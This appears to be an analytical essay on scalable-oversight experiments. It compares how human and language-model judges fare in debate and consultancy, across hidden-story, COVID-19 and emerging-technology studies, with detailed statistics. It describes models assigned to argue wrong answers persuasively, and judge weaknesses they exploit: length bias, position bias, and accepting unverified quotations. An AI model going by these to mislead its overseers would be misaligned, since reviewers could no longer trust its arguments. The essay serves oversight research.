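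Comparing weaker and stronger model judges would not have revealed the problem. On the 400 questions, stronger judges did clearly better in debate but hardly better in consultancy. A researcher extending this trend to people, who were better judges still, would have expected them to do well in debate but poorly in consultancy, where they actually scored 78 per cent.

### Asking questions and pooling votes

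The paper also tests several changes to the protocols, and here people and models sometimes disagreed about whether a change helped at all.

In interactive debate, the judge can comment or ask a question after each round. Human accuracy was the same with and without this option. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to direct the debaters towards whatever was still unclear. On the 400 questions, interaction made every model judge less accurate. The comparison is not quite fair, because human judges asked their own questions, while GPT-4-Turbo asked them in the experiments with model judges. Models may have asked worse questions than people did, or handled the longer exchange less well. Either way, someone who tested only model judges would have concluded that interaction lowers accuracy, though it had no such effect on people.

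Pooling several verdicts on the same question produced a sharper difference between human and model judges. Each question had four to eight human verdicts per protocol, and combining them improved accuracy under every protocol, by up to ten points. The best methods weighted each vote by the judge's confidence and raised accuracy in debate from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98. Taking the majority of several GPT-4-Turbo votes raised its accuracy by four points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy.

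The human and model votes were not comparable, so this is not clear evidence that people and models respond differently to consultancy. The model's votes were repeated samples from one judge, and repetition helps only if the judge is right more often than not. If a particular consultant has a 60 per cent chance of fooling the model, the majority of three independent votes will be wrong about 65 per cent of the time. The human votes came from different people who had read different transcripts, and the answer the consultant defended was chosen at random for each transcript. A pool of six people would therefore almost always include some who had read the case for the right answer and some who had read the case for the wrong one, which made pooled consultancy rather like a debate.

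Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether pooling mainly corrects judges' mistakes or evens out differences between the debaters' performances. A fairer comparison would give several different model judges the same transcripts as the human judges.

### Debaters who persuade models

To compare debaters, the team used Elo ratings, a system that chess players developed to measure skill. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the higher-rated one will win:

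expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d / 400))

Here d is the higher rating minus the lower one. A lead of zero predicts a win rate of 50 per cent, and a lead of 100 points predicts 64 per cent. A debater won whenever the judge chose its answer, right or wrong, so the rating measures persuasiveness. Twenty debaters, made from four language models with various ways of improving their arguments, played 40 matches of 291 questions each. Three model judges supplied the ratings.

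The researchers then picked two of the weaker debaters for people to judge, one using Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and the other using GPT-3.5-Turbo (rated −60). The formula predicts that model judges would choose Claude's answer in about 69 per cent of matches between the two. GPT-4-Turbo, the debater in the main experiment, was rated 141, only 62 points above Claude, which predicts a win rate of 59 per cent against Claude.

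People were clearly less accurate when judging debates between weaker debaters than when judging GPT-4-Turbo's, and the model judges' accuracy also rose with the debaters' ratings. But people's accuracy was nearly the same for the two weaker debaters, whose ratings differed by 139 points. Khan and colleagues infer that people would rate the debaters differently and that people and models "differ in what they are persuaded by".

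The inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Human judges saw each debater argue only against a copy of itself, never Claude against GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the researchers measured how often the judges found the right answer. Two debaters could produce the same accuracy even if people found one much more persuasive, because the advantage of defending the truth might be equally large for both. The 519 human judgments were also split across two debaters and two protocols, so a difference of a few points could easily have been missed. A human Elo rating, calculated from matches between different debaters, would settle the question.

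Even the model judges didn't fully agree with each other. All three put the same three versions of GPT-4-Turbo at the top, but one version of Claude 2.1 ranked fourth with the GPT-4-Turbo judge, seventh with Claude 2.1 and eighth with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The researchers think this is because GPT-4-Turbo had selected that debater's arguments, so they fit its own preferences best.

### Biases that could differ between protocols

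Khan and colleagues also looked for specific biases in the model judges. Several of those they found could cause differential error.

One bias was a preference for long arguments. When Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo wrote arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words and a model judged their debates, the longer arguments earned higher Elo ratings. Before the researchers introduced word limits, they could not tell whether a new method had improved the arguments or just lengthened them. Equal limits prevent either debater from winning by length. But a consultant has no opponent, so if length makes an argument more convincing, the judge will accept more consultants, including the dishonest ones. The limit of 900 words per transcript restricts this effect but may not remove it.

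Some model judges also favoured whichever answer appeared in a certain position. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so most, while GPT-4-Turbo was about as consistent as people were. When swapping the answers changed GPT-4-Turbo's verdict, the model usually became less confident, but in some cases it was more than 98 per cent confident in both verdicts. The researchers had the models judge every debate twice, once with the answers in each order, and averaged the results.

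Averaging stops a judge from gaining by luck when the right answer is in the position the judge favours, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate. Verdicts that depend only on position will be right half the time. If position decides a fifth of a judge's verdicts and the judge is right on 90 per cent of the others, it scores 82 per cent. If this happened under one protocol but not another, it would create an eight-point difference unrelated to how well the protocols work for people.

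Model judges also accepted quotations that the program had failed to verify. To test this, the team altered transcripts for 150 questions, for example by marking a debater's verified quotations as unverified. With an early version of the judge's instructions, the changes did not affect accuracy. With stricter instructions, accuracy fell when the correct debater lost its verified quotations and was high when the incorrect one did. A judge that accepts unverified quotations is less likely to be misled in debate than in consultancy, because an opponent can point out that a quotation is unverified. Looser instructions might therefore have made debate look even better. The size of the difference between protocols, as measured with a model judge, depends on the wording of the judge's prompt as well as on the protocols themselves.

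GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident under every protocol, whereas people in debates were underconfident. This doesn't affect the accuracies in the main comparison, which count every verdict equally, but it would matter if an overseer used only confident verdicts and sent the rest for further checks. In debates without interaction, dropping human verdicts with less than 75 per cent confidence left 65 per cent of the questions, and people were right on 94 per cent of those. The same rule works less well for a model that is confident about its mistakes. In consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo was not very accurate even on the few verdicts it was most sure of.

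### Agreement on single verdicts

The paper reports no item-level agreement between people and models, and apparently nobody has published a figure for this experiment. It should be possible to calculate one, because the team released its human judgments and had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same transcripts that people had read when it studied overconfidence. An analyst would still have to decide what counts as the model's verdict when its choice changes after the answers are swapped.

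If people and the model judged the same items, the gaps of 24 and 12 points between their average accuracies mean that they agreed on at most 76 per cent of consultancies and 88 per cent of debates. Agreement could have been as low as 32 per cent in consultancy and 64 per cent in debate. Even with the highest possible agreement, the bound from the constructed example would have allowed an error of up to 36 points in the treatment effect, three times the actual error.

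The researchers have informally described one related comparison, without giving figures. They gave a GPT-4 judge the transcripts that Michael and colleagues had collected from human debaters and consultants, and it agreed with the human judges much more often in debate than in consultancy. Chance alone would produce some difference, since independent judges with the accuracies from Khan and colleagues' hidden-story experiment would agree on about 70 per cent of debates and 52 per cent of consultancies. Kappa on right and wrong verdicts would show whether people and the model found the same debates difficult.

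## Debate over COVID-19 claims: low agreement on items, the same preferred protocol

Khan and colleagues report accuracies for people and models in their hidden-story experiment, but not how often the two agreed on single verdicts. Rahman and colleagues report both for debates about COVID-19. Their plain model judge, which was not told to imitate anyone, gave the same verdict as people on 67.9 per cent of debate items and 52.2 per cent of consultancy items. Despite this low agreement, people and all the model judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy, although one model showed an effect almost twice as large as the human one.

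### Claims that people already believed or doubted

The claims came from Check-COVID, a collection of news claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to find claims where the wrong answer was plausible and a person's existing beliefs might matter. Further selection by hand left 121 claims. One is that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, and another is that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure.

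GPT-4o also played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite web pages that the researchers had collected for each side, some from unreliable sites. The judge saw only the arguments. Every session had three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. Human judges gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after each session.

The 68 judges came from Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and the other half were skeptical, meaning they thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. After removing poor-quality sessions, the researchers had 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

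One skeptical judge started out 75 per cent confident in the claim that air conditioning had carried droplets containing the virus, which the dataset counts as true. The consultant had to argue that the claim was false and blamed poor ventilation instead. The judge raised a relevant objection, asking whether air conditioners recirculate air that may contain the virus. The consultant conceded that they recirculate air but denied that this spread infection, and the judge ended up 100 per cent confident that the claim was false.

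### The human effect

Human judges were right in 70.1 per cent of debates and 60.0 per cent of consultancies, a statistically significant difference of about ten percentage points. Before debates, 63.2 per cent of their initial answers were right, compared with 61.4 per cent before consultancies. Debate improved their accuracy by about seven points, while consultancy lowered it by a little over one.

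Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for skeptical judges, and the smaller figure was not significant (p = 0.2). In the mainstream group, the advantage came from judges keeping right answers more often in debates. These judges switched from wrong to right in about 15 per cent of sessions under both protocols, but from right to wrong in 22.9 per cent of consultancies and 8.6 per cent of debates.

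The comparison was not randomised. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Both this selection and the earlier practice could have raised the debate scores. The similar first answers suggest that the debate judges didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may still have been better at weighing arguments. Subtracting the first answers reduces the effect from ten points to about eight, but doesn't correct for skill at judging. Comparing the same 51 people under both protocols would remove the effect of selection, but the effect of practice would remain.

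The effect may also depend on the topic. In the published version of their paper, Rahman and colleagues added human judges for climate change claims and reported an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The advantage was 10 points on COVID-19 claims, so it was presumably about 4 on climate claims.

### What agreement of 68 and 52 per cent guarantees

The bound from the constructed example adds the two disagreement rates:

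|model effect − human effect| ≤ (1 − 0.679) + (1 − 0.522) ≈ 0.80

The model effect can differ from the human effect by up to 80 points, so a human effect of +10 is compatible with any model effect from −70 to +90. We therefore can't usefully predict from the agreement figures whether the model's verdicts would show the same effect, or even one with the same sign.

They also say less about single verdicts than the comparison with coin flipping suggests. Rahman and colleagues found that agreement in debate was significantly above 50 per cent. But people were right in 70.1 per cent of debates and plain GPT-4o in 69.8 per cent, and two judges with those accuracies would agree on 58 per cent of debates even if their successes were independent:

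0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302 ≈ 0.58

If the agreement figures are for GPT-4o, as they appear to be, its agreement with people was about ten points higher than that. Kappa, with verdicts coded as right or wrong, is about 0.24.

In consultancy, the model and human judges agreed on 52.2 per cent of items, which is not significantly different from 50 per cent. Two judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time would agree on 52 per cent of items by chance. Knowing that a person had judged a particular consultancy correctly was therefore little or no help in predicting whether the model had.

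That agreement is surprisingly low if the model's consultant argued for the same answer as the person's. Rahman and colleagues' counts imply that people accepted the consultant's answer 84 per cent of the time when it was right and 63 per cent when it was wrong. A judge that accepted every consultant's answer would therefore have agreed with people on 73 per cent of items. Either the plain model accepted consultants' answers much less often than people did, or its consultant sometimes argued for the opposite answer to the one the person heard. The paper says that the models judged each claim under "identical interventions", which doesn't settle whether the consultants were assigned the same answer.

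### The same protocol, with a larger lead

The experiment had three model judges besides plain GPT-4o. One was Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from Alibaba. The other two were versions of GPT-4o that imitated the human participants, one with a private persona and one with a public persona. The debaters and consultants had information about the person being imitated only when the persona was public.

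| Judge | Debate | Consultancy | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.1% | 60.0% | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.7% | 51.7% | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 69.8% | 50.8–69.8% | 0–19 |
| GPT-4o, private persona | 77.3% | 58.3–77.3% | 0–19 |
| GPT-4o, public persona | 78.5% | 59.5–78.5% | 0–19 |

The ranges follow from the paper's statements that debate beat consultancy for every type of judge and that the gap was largest for Qwen. The paper shows the three GPT-4o judges' consultancy accuracies only as bars in a chart, without giving exact figures in the text.

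Qwen shows how misleading a match under one protocol can be. Its accuracy in debate was within a point of the human figure, so someone who had compared the judges only in debate would have called it an excellent stand-in. In consultancy it was 8.3 points less accurate than people, and this accounts for nearly all of the error in its effect:

19.0 − 10.1 = (70.7 − 70.1) − (51.7 − 60.0) = 0.6 + 8.3 = 8.9

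Assuming Qwen judged as many sessions as people did, the two effects differ by about two standard errors, so chance could explain part of the difference. The difference remains on other scales. Relative to consultancy, debate removed 25 per cent of people's errors and 39 per cent of Qwen's, and in log-odds the effect is 0.45 for people and 0.81 for Qwen. In the hidden-story experiment, by contrast, the share of errors removed was nearly the same for people and the model.

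In both experiments, a model judge scored barely above 50 per cent in consultancy, and so showed a larger advantage for debate over consultancy than human judges did. Rahman and colleagues also tested Qwen with weaker and stronger consultants. Correct consultants raised its accuracy and incorrect ones lowered it, by about the same amount whether the consultant was weak or strong. Qwen was therefore responding more to the consultant's position than to the quality of the argument.

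This also makes the agreement about which protocol is better less impressive. If a model believes most consultants, it will score close to 50 per cent in consultancy, so it will score higher in debate as long as it learns anything from hearing both sides. It need not resemble people in any other way. With only two protocols, the match could also be luck. Four model judges scored higher with debate, but three were GPT-4o with different instructions and all four judged the same claims, so their results are far from independent.

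GPT-4o was also the debater and the consultant, so when it judged, the advocates' only extra information was the web pages. The human judges probably had far less medical knowledge than the system whose arguments they were judging.

### The same claims, different conversations

The model judges assessed the same claims as the human judges, but in new sessions with different transcripts. They asked their own questions, and GPT-4o wrote new arguments in reply.

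One sample session concerned the false claim that an early version of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine produced little increase in neutralising antibodies. A model judge with a skeptical persona asked why 1.9 to 4.6 times the level found in recovered patients should count as little, and then asked for benchmarks from other vaccines. These are better questions than many people would have asked, and they led the consultant to cite results from two other vaccines, but the model still accepted the consultant's wrong answer.

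Because the sessions were separate, the agreement figures reflect differences between the conversations as well as between the judges. Agreement on identical transcripts would probably have been higher than 68 and 52 per cent, but these figures don't show by how much.

Rahman and colleagues have released their data, so an analyst could work out how often two people who judged the same claim in debate reached the same verdict. With 448 sessions per protocol and 121 claims, each claim had on average nearly four human verdicts under each protocol, all from separate conversations. If two people agreed only about 68 per cent of the time, the plain model would match a person as well as another person does. If they agreed 85 per cent of the time, it would be a poor match.

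Separate conversations are less of a problem for comparing treatment effects. When the judge can ask questions, choosing them is part of the protocol, and a researcher who used a model instead of people would let it choose its own. The effect measured with the model should therefore include whatever its questions contribute. Using identical transcripts would test only whether the model and people respond in the same way to the same arguments. The most informative experiment would use both shared transcripts and separate sessions. If the effects matched on shared transcripts but not in separate sessions, the model's questions would be the likely cause.

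The human judges also committed to an answer before they heard any arguments, while the model judges were instructed to give a verdict only at the end. The mainstream judges' advantage in debate came entirely from being talked out of right answers less often. A model that has not stated an answer might be less likely to defend one, so a similar effect in models could have a different cause.

### Imitating the participants

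Rahman and colleagues used personas to try to make GPT-4o judge more like particular people. They gave the model each human participant's details, including age, gender, politics, income, education and religion, along with the participant's yes-or-no answers to thirteen questions about COVID-19. The model then judged the claims as that person. This roughly tests whether a model judge that agrees with people more often also estimates the protocol effect better.

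Agreement rose from 52.2 to 64.7 per cent in consultancy, a large and statistically significant improvement, but hardly changed in debate (67.9 to 66.1 per cent). The paper gives only one set of agreement figures for personas and doesn't make clear whether they are for the private or the public version.

Giving the model a persona moved its accuracy in debate further from that of human judges. Without a persona, the model was within half a percentage point of them, but it scored 7.2 points higher than they did with the private persona and 8.4 points higher with the public one. The agreement rate in debate barely changed, but agreement beyond chance fell, because judges that are right more often also agree more often by chance. Independent judges with these accuracies would agree on 61 per cent of debates, up from 58 per cent without a persona, and kappa falls from about 0.24 to between 0.12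 and 0.13.

Rahman and colleagues present the higher accuracy as a success, and it is one for a developer who wants to automate oversight. But a model standing in for human judges should match their accuracy. This model scored 78 per cent while playing people with these beliefs and backgrounds, seven or eight points more than the people themselves, so it did not imitate them well.

To match the human effect of 10.1 points despite this error, the private persona would have to score 67.2 per cent in consultancy and the public one 68.4, both well above the 60.0 per cent that people scored. The published results show only that the personas' effects were positive and smaller than Qwen's 19 points. The plain model's effect lies in the same range, so the results don't show whether personas brought the effect closer to the human one. The higher agreement doesn't show this either, because it lowers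 the bound on the error only from 80 points to 69.

The persona judges might have been more accurate because their instructions had stricter rules about evidence than the plain judge's, rather than because of their personas. The rules told them to count evidence as verified only if it came with a source address, to challenge claims without citations, and, in debates, to notice when a debater repeated evidence. In the hidden-story experiment, stricter instructions about quotations changed how a model judge responded to unverified evidence, so the rules alone could have improved accuracy here. Separating the two influences would require testing a judge with the strict rules and no persona, and another with the loose rules and a persona.

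The public version differs more from the human experiment than the private version does. Its debaters and consultants received the judge's profile and were told to use it to their advantage, whereas those in the human experiment knew nothing about their judges. The private version is therefore better for predicting results for people under the original conditions.

### Effects that differ between groups of judges

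The human effect of ten points is an average over two groups. If w is the share of judges with mainstream views, the expected effect is:

effect = w × 15.2 + (1 − w) × 4.7

The study had about equal numbers of sessions from mainstream and skeptical judges, which gives an effect of 10 points. The expected effect would be about 13 points with four mainstream judges for every skeptical one, and about 7 if that ratio were reversed. A plain model judge gives one estimate, which can't be right for all of these populations. A set of personas could in principle give the right estimate for each, because a researcher could mix them in any proportion.

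For this to work, the personas would have to reproduce the difference between the groups, most of which arose in consultancy. In debate, the mainstream judges were right 71.1 per cent of the time and the skeptical judges 69.0 per cent. In consultancy, both groups accepted more than 80 per cent of the consultants who were right, but the skeptical judges rejected 47 per cent of those who were wrong, compared with 29 per cent for the mainstream judges. A faithful mainstream persona would have to accept wrong consultants more often than a skeptical persona does.

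In their main results, Rahman and colleagues break the personas' performance down by belief group only for agreement:

| Agreement with people | Mainstream judges | Skeptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, plain model | 53.7% | 50.7% |
| Consultancy, persona | 67.4% | 62.0% |
| Debate, plain model | 65.5% | 70.4% |
| Debate, persona | 67.2% | 64.8% |

In consultancy, giving the model a persona improved its agreement with both mainstream and skeptical people. In debate, its agreement with skeptical people fell by 5.6 points when it adopted their beliefs, although a change of that size could be chance. To tell whether debate helped the mainstream personas more than the skeptical ones, we would need the accuracy of each group of personas under each protocol, which these figures don't include.

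The difference between the two groups of human judges is itself uncertain. Rahman and colleagues tested it with a regression that allowed for repeated sessions by the same person. The factor by which debate multiplied the odds of a correct verdict was 1.55 times as large for mainstream judges as for skeptical ones, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 2.74, so the true effect could be the same in both groups (p = 0.13). If sessions are treated as independent, a study would need nearly three times as many to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size. Until someone runs a human study that large, we could not call a set of personas wrong for showing equal effects in the two groups.

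## Debate about unfamiliar technologies: people gained and most models did not

In the hidden-story and COVID-19 experiments, people and models were both more accurate in debate than in consultancy. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent when they read a debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent when they questioned a consultant. But Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, became less accurate under both protocols, falling from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent in debate and from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent in consultancy.

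Each judge's initial accuracy can explain much of the difference between people and models described in the title *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the only one of the eight model judges to work under consultancy, so the other seven have no protocol effect to compare with the human one.

### A hundred questions in ten topics

The questions cover a hundred subtopics in ten topics, including nuclear fusion, bioprinting and images of black holes. Each topic has a general pair of statements, one true and one false, such as that humans have or have not achieved controlled fusion on Earth. Each subtopic has a specific pair, and the judge has to choose between those two statements. In one fusion pair, the true statement is that the Joint European Torus, a research reactor, produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy,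 and the false one is that the reactor never generated any plasma. A person who thinks controlled fusion is still out of reach will tend to choose the false statement.

Rahman and colleagues had used COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people hold firm views. Carro and colleagues wanted subjects on which people had weaker opinions. They wrote the statements themselves, and no outside expert checked them.

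Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates. About 690 people took part through Prolific, and the researchers kept 507 responses after removing participants who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. The five group sizes they report add up to 493. Each participant took part in one condition and answered before and after it. One group questioned a consultant, and another read a debate about the question they had to judge. A third group read a debate about one subtopic and then judged a different subtopic within the same topic (cross-subtopic debate). The last two groups read a debate and then discussed it, one with other people and the other with two language models.

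### What debate did for people

The reported percentages for consultancy and ordinary debate correspond to these counts:

| Protocol | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 | 39 | 18 | 16 |
| Debate | 92 | 38 | 53 | 4 | 19 |

The improvement in debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), and the change in consultancy was not (p = 1.0). Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy "whereas consultancy does not". But they report no direct comparison of the two protocols for human judges, and these two results do not by themselves show that the protocols' effects differ.

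Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, showed how badly this shortcut can mislead. Suppose two treatments work equally well, and a test of each against its own baseline has probability q of reaching significance. Then:

probability that exactly one test is significant = 2 × q × (1 − q)

If q is one half, this probability is also one half, so a researcher would report a difference between two identical treatments half the time. The error is common. According to *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, only 29 per cent of the analyses that asked whether a treatment affected the sexes differently tested the difference. Most of the rest compared p-values instead.

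The difference between debate and consultancy, calculated from the counts, depends on whether we compare final accuracy or the change in accuracy. After the session, people were right 8.9 percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −6 to +24. The change in accuracy was 18.8 points higher in debate, with an interval from about 2 to 36.

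The two answers differ because the debate group was ten points less accurate than the consultancy group before anyone had read an argument. A group that starts low by chance usually improves somewhat on a second attempt, which inflates its gain. The two discussion groups provide a check because their members also answered after reading a debate and before talking to anyone. They started at 52.0 and 50.5 per cent and gained 11.0 and 3.8 points. Among all 324 people who read a debate on their own question, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent, a gain of ten points (interval 5 to 16) instead of sixteen.

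With these larger numbers, final accuracy is 9.9 points higher with debate than with consultancy, though the interval still includes zero (−2 to +22). This difference is close to the human effect of about ten points in both earlier experiments. On its own, this study gives good evidence that people's answers improved after a debate, and weaker evidence that debate was better for them than consultancy.

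People changed their minds in a similar way to those in the COVID-19 experiment. Debate corrected wrong answers in 21 per cent of sessions and consultancy in 20 per cent, but people gave up right answers in only 4 per cent of debates, compared with 22.5 per cent of consultancies. So if debate has an advantage, it is mainly that it protects people from a persuasive adviser who is wrong. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly.

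### Models that already knew most of the answers

The model judges also answered before and after each debate, and they judged every debate twice, once with the arguments in each order. The table gives the results for the five proprietary models when they had no instructions about what to believe. The last two columns, calculated from the published percentages, show how many of its initially right answers each judge lost and how many of its initially wrong answers it corrected.

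| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (all 324) | 48.5% | 58.6% | 16% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 10% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 1% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 6% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 6% | 63% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement was significant (p = 0.044). However, these models had little room to improve. A judge that starts at 85 per cent can gain at most 15 points, and Gemini 3 Flash could gain only seven. The people in the main debate group started at 41 per cent and could have gained 59 points.

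A high starting point also gives a judge more right answers to lose. Suppose people had been right as often as Claude Sonnet 4 at the start, and had then changed their minds at the rates in the table. Their final accuracy would have been:

0.853 × 0.84 + 0.147 × 0.35 ≈ 0.77

From Claude's starting point, people would have lost about eight points, slightly more than Claude did. Claude would have gained about four points if it had started from people's 48.5 per cent and kept its own rates. The opposite signs in the headline result therefore come largely from the different starting points, although people still gained more from 48.5 per cent than Claude would have.

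This calculation assumes that how often a judge changes its mind doesn't depend on how much it knows. That is probably unfair to people, since someone who knows the answer is harder to talk out of it than someone who guessed it. The models' rates of correcting errors are also imprecise, because GPT-5.2 had only 30 wrong answers to correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 and Gemini 3 Flash 14. Still, all three corrected a larger share of their mistakes than people did. The paper's title describes Claude Sonnet 4 fairly well, but not these three models.

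Prior knowledge may also explain why models gained so much more in the hidden-story experiment. Carro and colleagues point out that the judges there had no prior knowledge of the answers, started near chance and had to rely on what the debaters told them. The facts about fusion or supersonic flight were probably in the models' training data, so a debate could add little and might mislead a judge that was already right. Knowledge can also distort the comparison in the other direction. *Confirmation bias* (2026) re-analysed earlier oversight work and found that people's knowledge that the models lacked had probably contributed to its positive results.

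The three small open models were less accurate after a debate. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4 to 62.8 per cent, Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2 to 58.6 and Gemma-3-4B from 72.3 to 47.5. The fall for Gemma-3-4B was significant. A ceiling effect can't explain these results, since all three models got at least a quarter of the answers wrong before the debate.

A better explanation is that they favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right after 83.3 per cent of debates when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4 per cent when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7 and 27.3 per cent. Each judge saw both orders, so this bias pulled its accuracy down towards 50 per cent. The judges may also have been too weak. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on consultancy when the judge was above a certain capability level.

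### Beliefs written into the prompt

Carro and colleagues wanted model judges that started out wrong as often as people, so they put a general belief into each judge's instructions. Half the judges received the true belief, for example that humans have built supersonic aircraft, and half received the false one. This lowered most models' starting accuracy to between 50 and 54 per cent, which left room for debate to raise the average. The table shows accuracy before and after debate.

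| Model judge | All judges | Given the true belief | Given the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3 → 50.8% | 91.4 → 93.4% | 13.1 → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.5 → 52.5% | 86.4 → 99.5% | 16.7 → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 → 60.9% | 89.9 → 95.0% | 17.7 → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5 → 53.8% | 99.0 → 100% | 6.1 → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3 → 60.1% | 97.0 → 100% | 3.5 → 20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.1 → 51.3% | 81.0 → 70.0% | 25.2 → 32.5% |
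| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1 → 43.8% | 81.5 → 74.1% | 44.7 → 13.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44.2 → 39.8% | 77.0 → 62.0% | 11.3 → 17.5% |

GPT-4o now improved significantly, by seven points, and so did Gemini 2.5 Pro, by ten, which equals the gain across all 324 people. Whether debate appears to help a model therefore depends partly on the beliefs the prompt assigns it.

The averages also hide large changes. Debate pushed GPT-5.2 further towards whatever the researchers had told it to believe. It gained 13 points when that belief was true and lost 11 when it was false, so its average rose by only one point.

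Claude Sonnet 4 also judged consultancies with injected beliefs, so we can see how such movements change a protocol effect. The table compares final accuracies. People judged with the general beliefs they already had.

| General belief | People: consultancy | People: debate | Human effect | Claude: consultancy | Claude: debate | Claude effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 58.3% | 70.2% | +11.9 | 75.0% | 93.4% | +18.4 |
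| False | 34.4% | 44.4% | +10.1 | 21.0% | 8.1% | −12.9 |

With equal numbers of both kinds of judge, Claude's effect is (18.4 − 12.9) / 2 ≈ +2.8 points. It would be +10.6 if three quarters of the judges held the true belief, which would appear to match the human effect closely, and −5.1 if only one quarter did. The researcher's choice of proportion therefore determines the sign of the model's effect. On these figures, the proportion would hardly change the human effect, though the human effects in the two rows are each uncertain by about 20 points.

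Carro and colleagues think that in consultancy Claude deferred to the consultant whatever it had believed before. Deferring lowers accuracy when the judge starts out right and raises it when the judge starts out wrong. In a debate, one speaker always supports the belief in the prompt, which may be why Claude kept that belief there.

The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. Judges were told to rely only on the assigned belief and the arguments, not on their general knowledge, but they could change their minds for sufficiently strong reasons. The researchers acknowledge that a model might find these instructions contradictory. A judge that keeps a false belief through a debate may simply be following these instructions. The printed debate prompt also repeated the judge's first answer, while the consultancy prompt did not. This reminder is probably not the main cause, since Claude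 moved in the same directions in group experiments without it.

The models' injected beliefs were also stronger than people's real ones. People's first answer on a subtopic matched their general belief 67 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the models. For the open models, the researchers also tried adding demographic personas and adjusting internal activations. Depending on the method, 58 to 79 per cent of first answers matched the intended belief, but debate did not significantly improve any open model's accuracy under any method.

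The groups that mixed people and models fit the title worst. Each contained one person and two model judges, one with the true belief and one with the false belief, and all three answered after the debate and before their discussion. The models' average accuracy rose by almost 13 points, from 52.9 to 65.7 per cent, while the people gained fewer than four points. The discussion then reduced the models' accuracy to 56.4 per cent, about the same as the people's 57.1.

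### Testing the difference between people and models

A claim that people respond to something and models do not is a claim that two effects differ. Statisticians call this a "difference of differences", or an interaction. *Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics* gives an example of what happens without a test for it, in which two comparisons have p-values of 0.009 and 0.011. At a threshold of 0.01, only the first is significant, although the evidence for the two is nearly the same.

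Carro and colleagues do not test judge type against protocol. Their published figures allow two rough tests, which treat every verdict as independent.

After reading a debate, people gained 10.2 points and Claude Sonnet 4, without an injected belief, lost 6.3. The difference of 16.5 points has an interval from about 9 to 24, so it is very unlikely to be chance, although the unequal starting points explain much of it. GPT-5.2 gained 5.6 points, and the interval for its difference from people runs from −2 to +11, so there is no good evidence that people benefited more than it did.

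The other test concerns the choice between protocols. Final accuracy was higher in the main debate group than with consultancy, by 8.9 points for people and 2.4 points for Claude without an injected belief. These effects differ by 6.5 points (interval about −11 to +24). If we use changes in accuracy instead, they differ by 17.3 points (interval −1 to +36).

Neither version establishes whether Claude's protocol effect differs from the human one. A non-significant result does not show that there is no difference (see *Interaction effect*), and these intervals include very large differences. A study would need more than 900 people under each protocol to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 6.5 points in final accuracy, even if the model's effect were known exactly.

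### The order of six protocols

Six protocols have results for both people and Claude Sonnet 4 with injected beliefs, enough to calculate a rank correlation. Two of them involve voting. For people, Carro and colleagues formed 72 artificial groups of three from those who had read the same debate, rather than running separate voting sessions, and counted each group's votes either equally or weighted by confidence. The Claude figures for consultancy and the two kinds of debate come from single judges, and those for the other three protocols come from panels of three.

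| Protocol | People or groups | Human accuracy (95% interval) | Human rank | Claude accuracy | Claude rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted voting | 72 groups | 65.3% (54–76) | 1 | 55.3% | 1 |
| Voting | 72 groups | 62.5% (51–74) | 2 | 53.8% | 2 |
| Deliberation | 127 people | 62.2% (54–71) | 3 | 50.0% | 5 |
| Cross-subtopic debate | 89 people | 58.4% (48–69) | 4 | 51.0% | 3 |
| Debate | 92 people | 57.6% (48–68) | 5 | 50.8% | 4 |
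| Consultancy | 80 people | 48.8% (38–60) | 6 | 48.0% | 6 |

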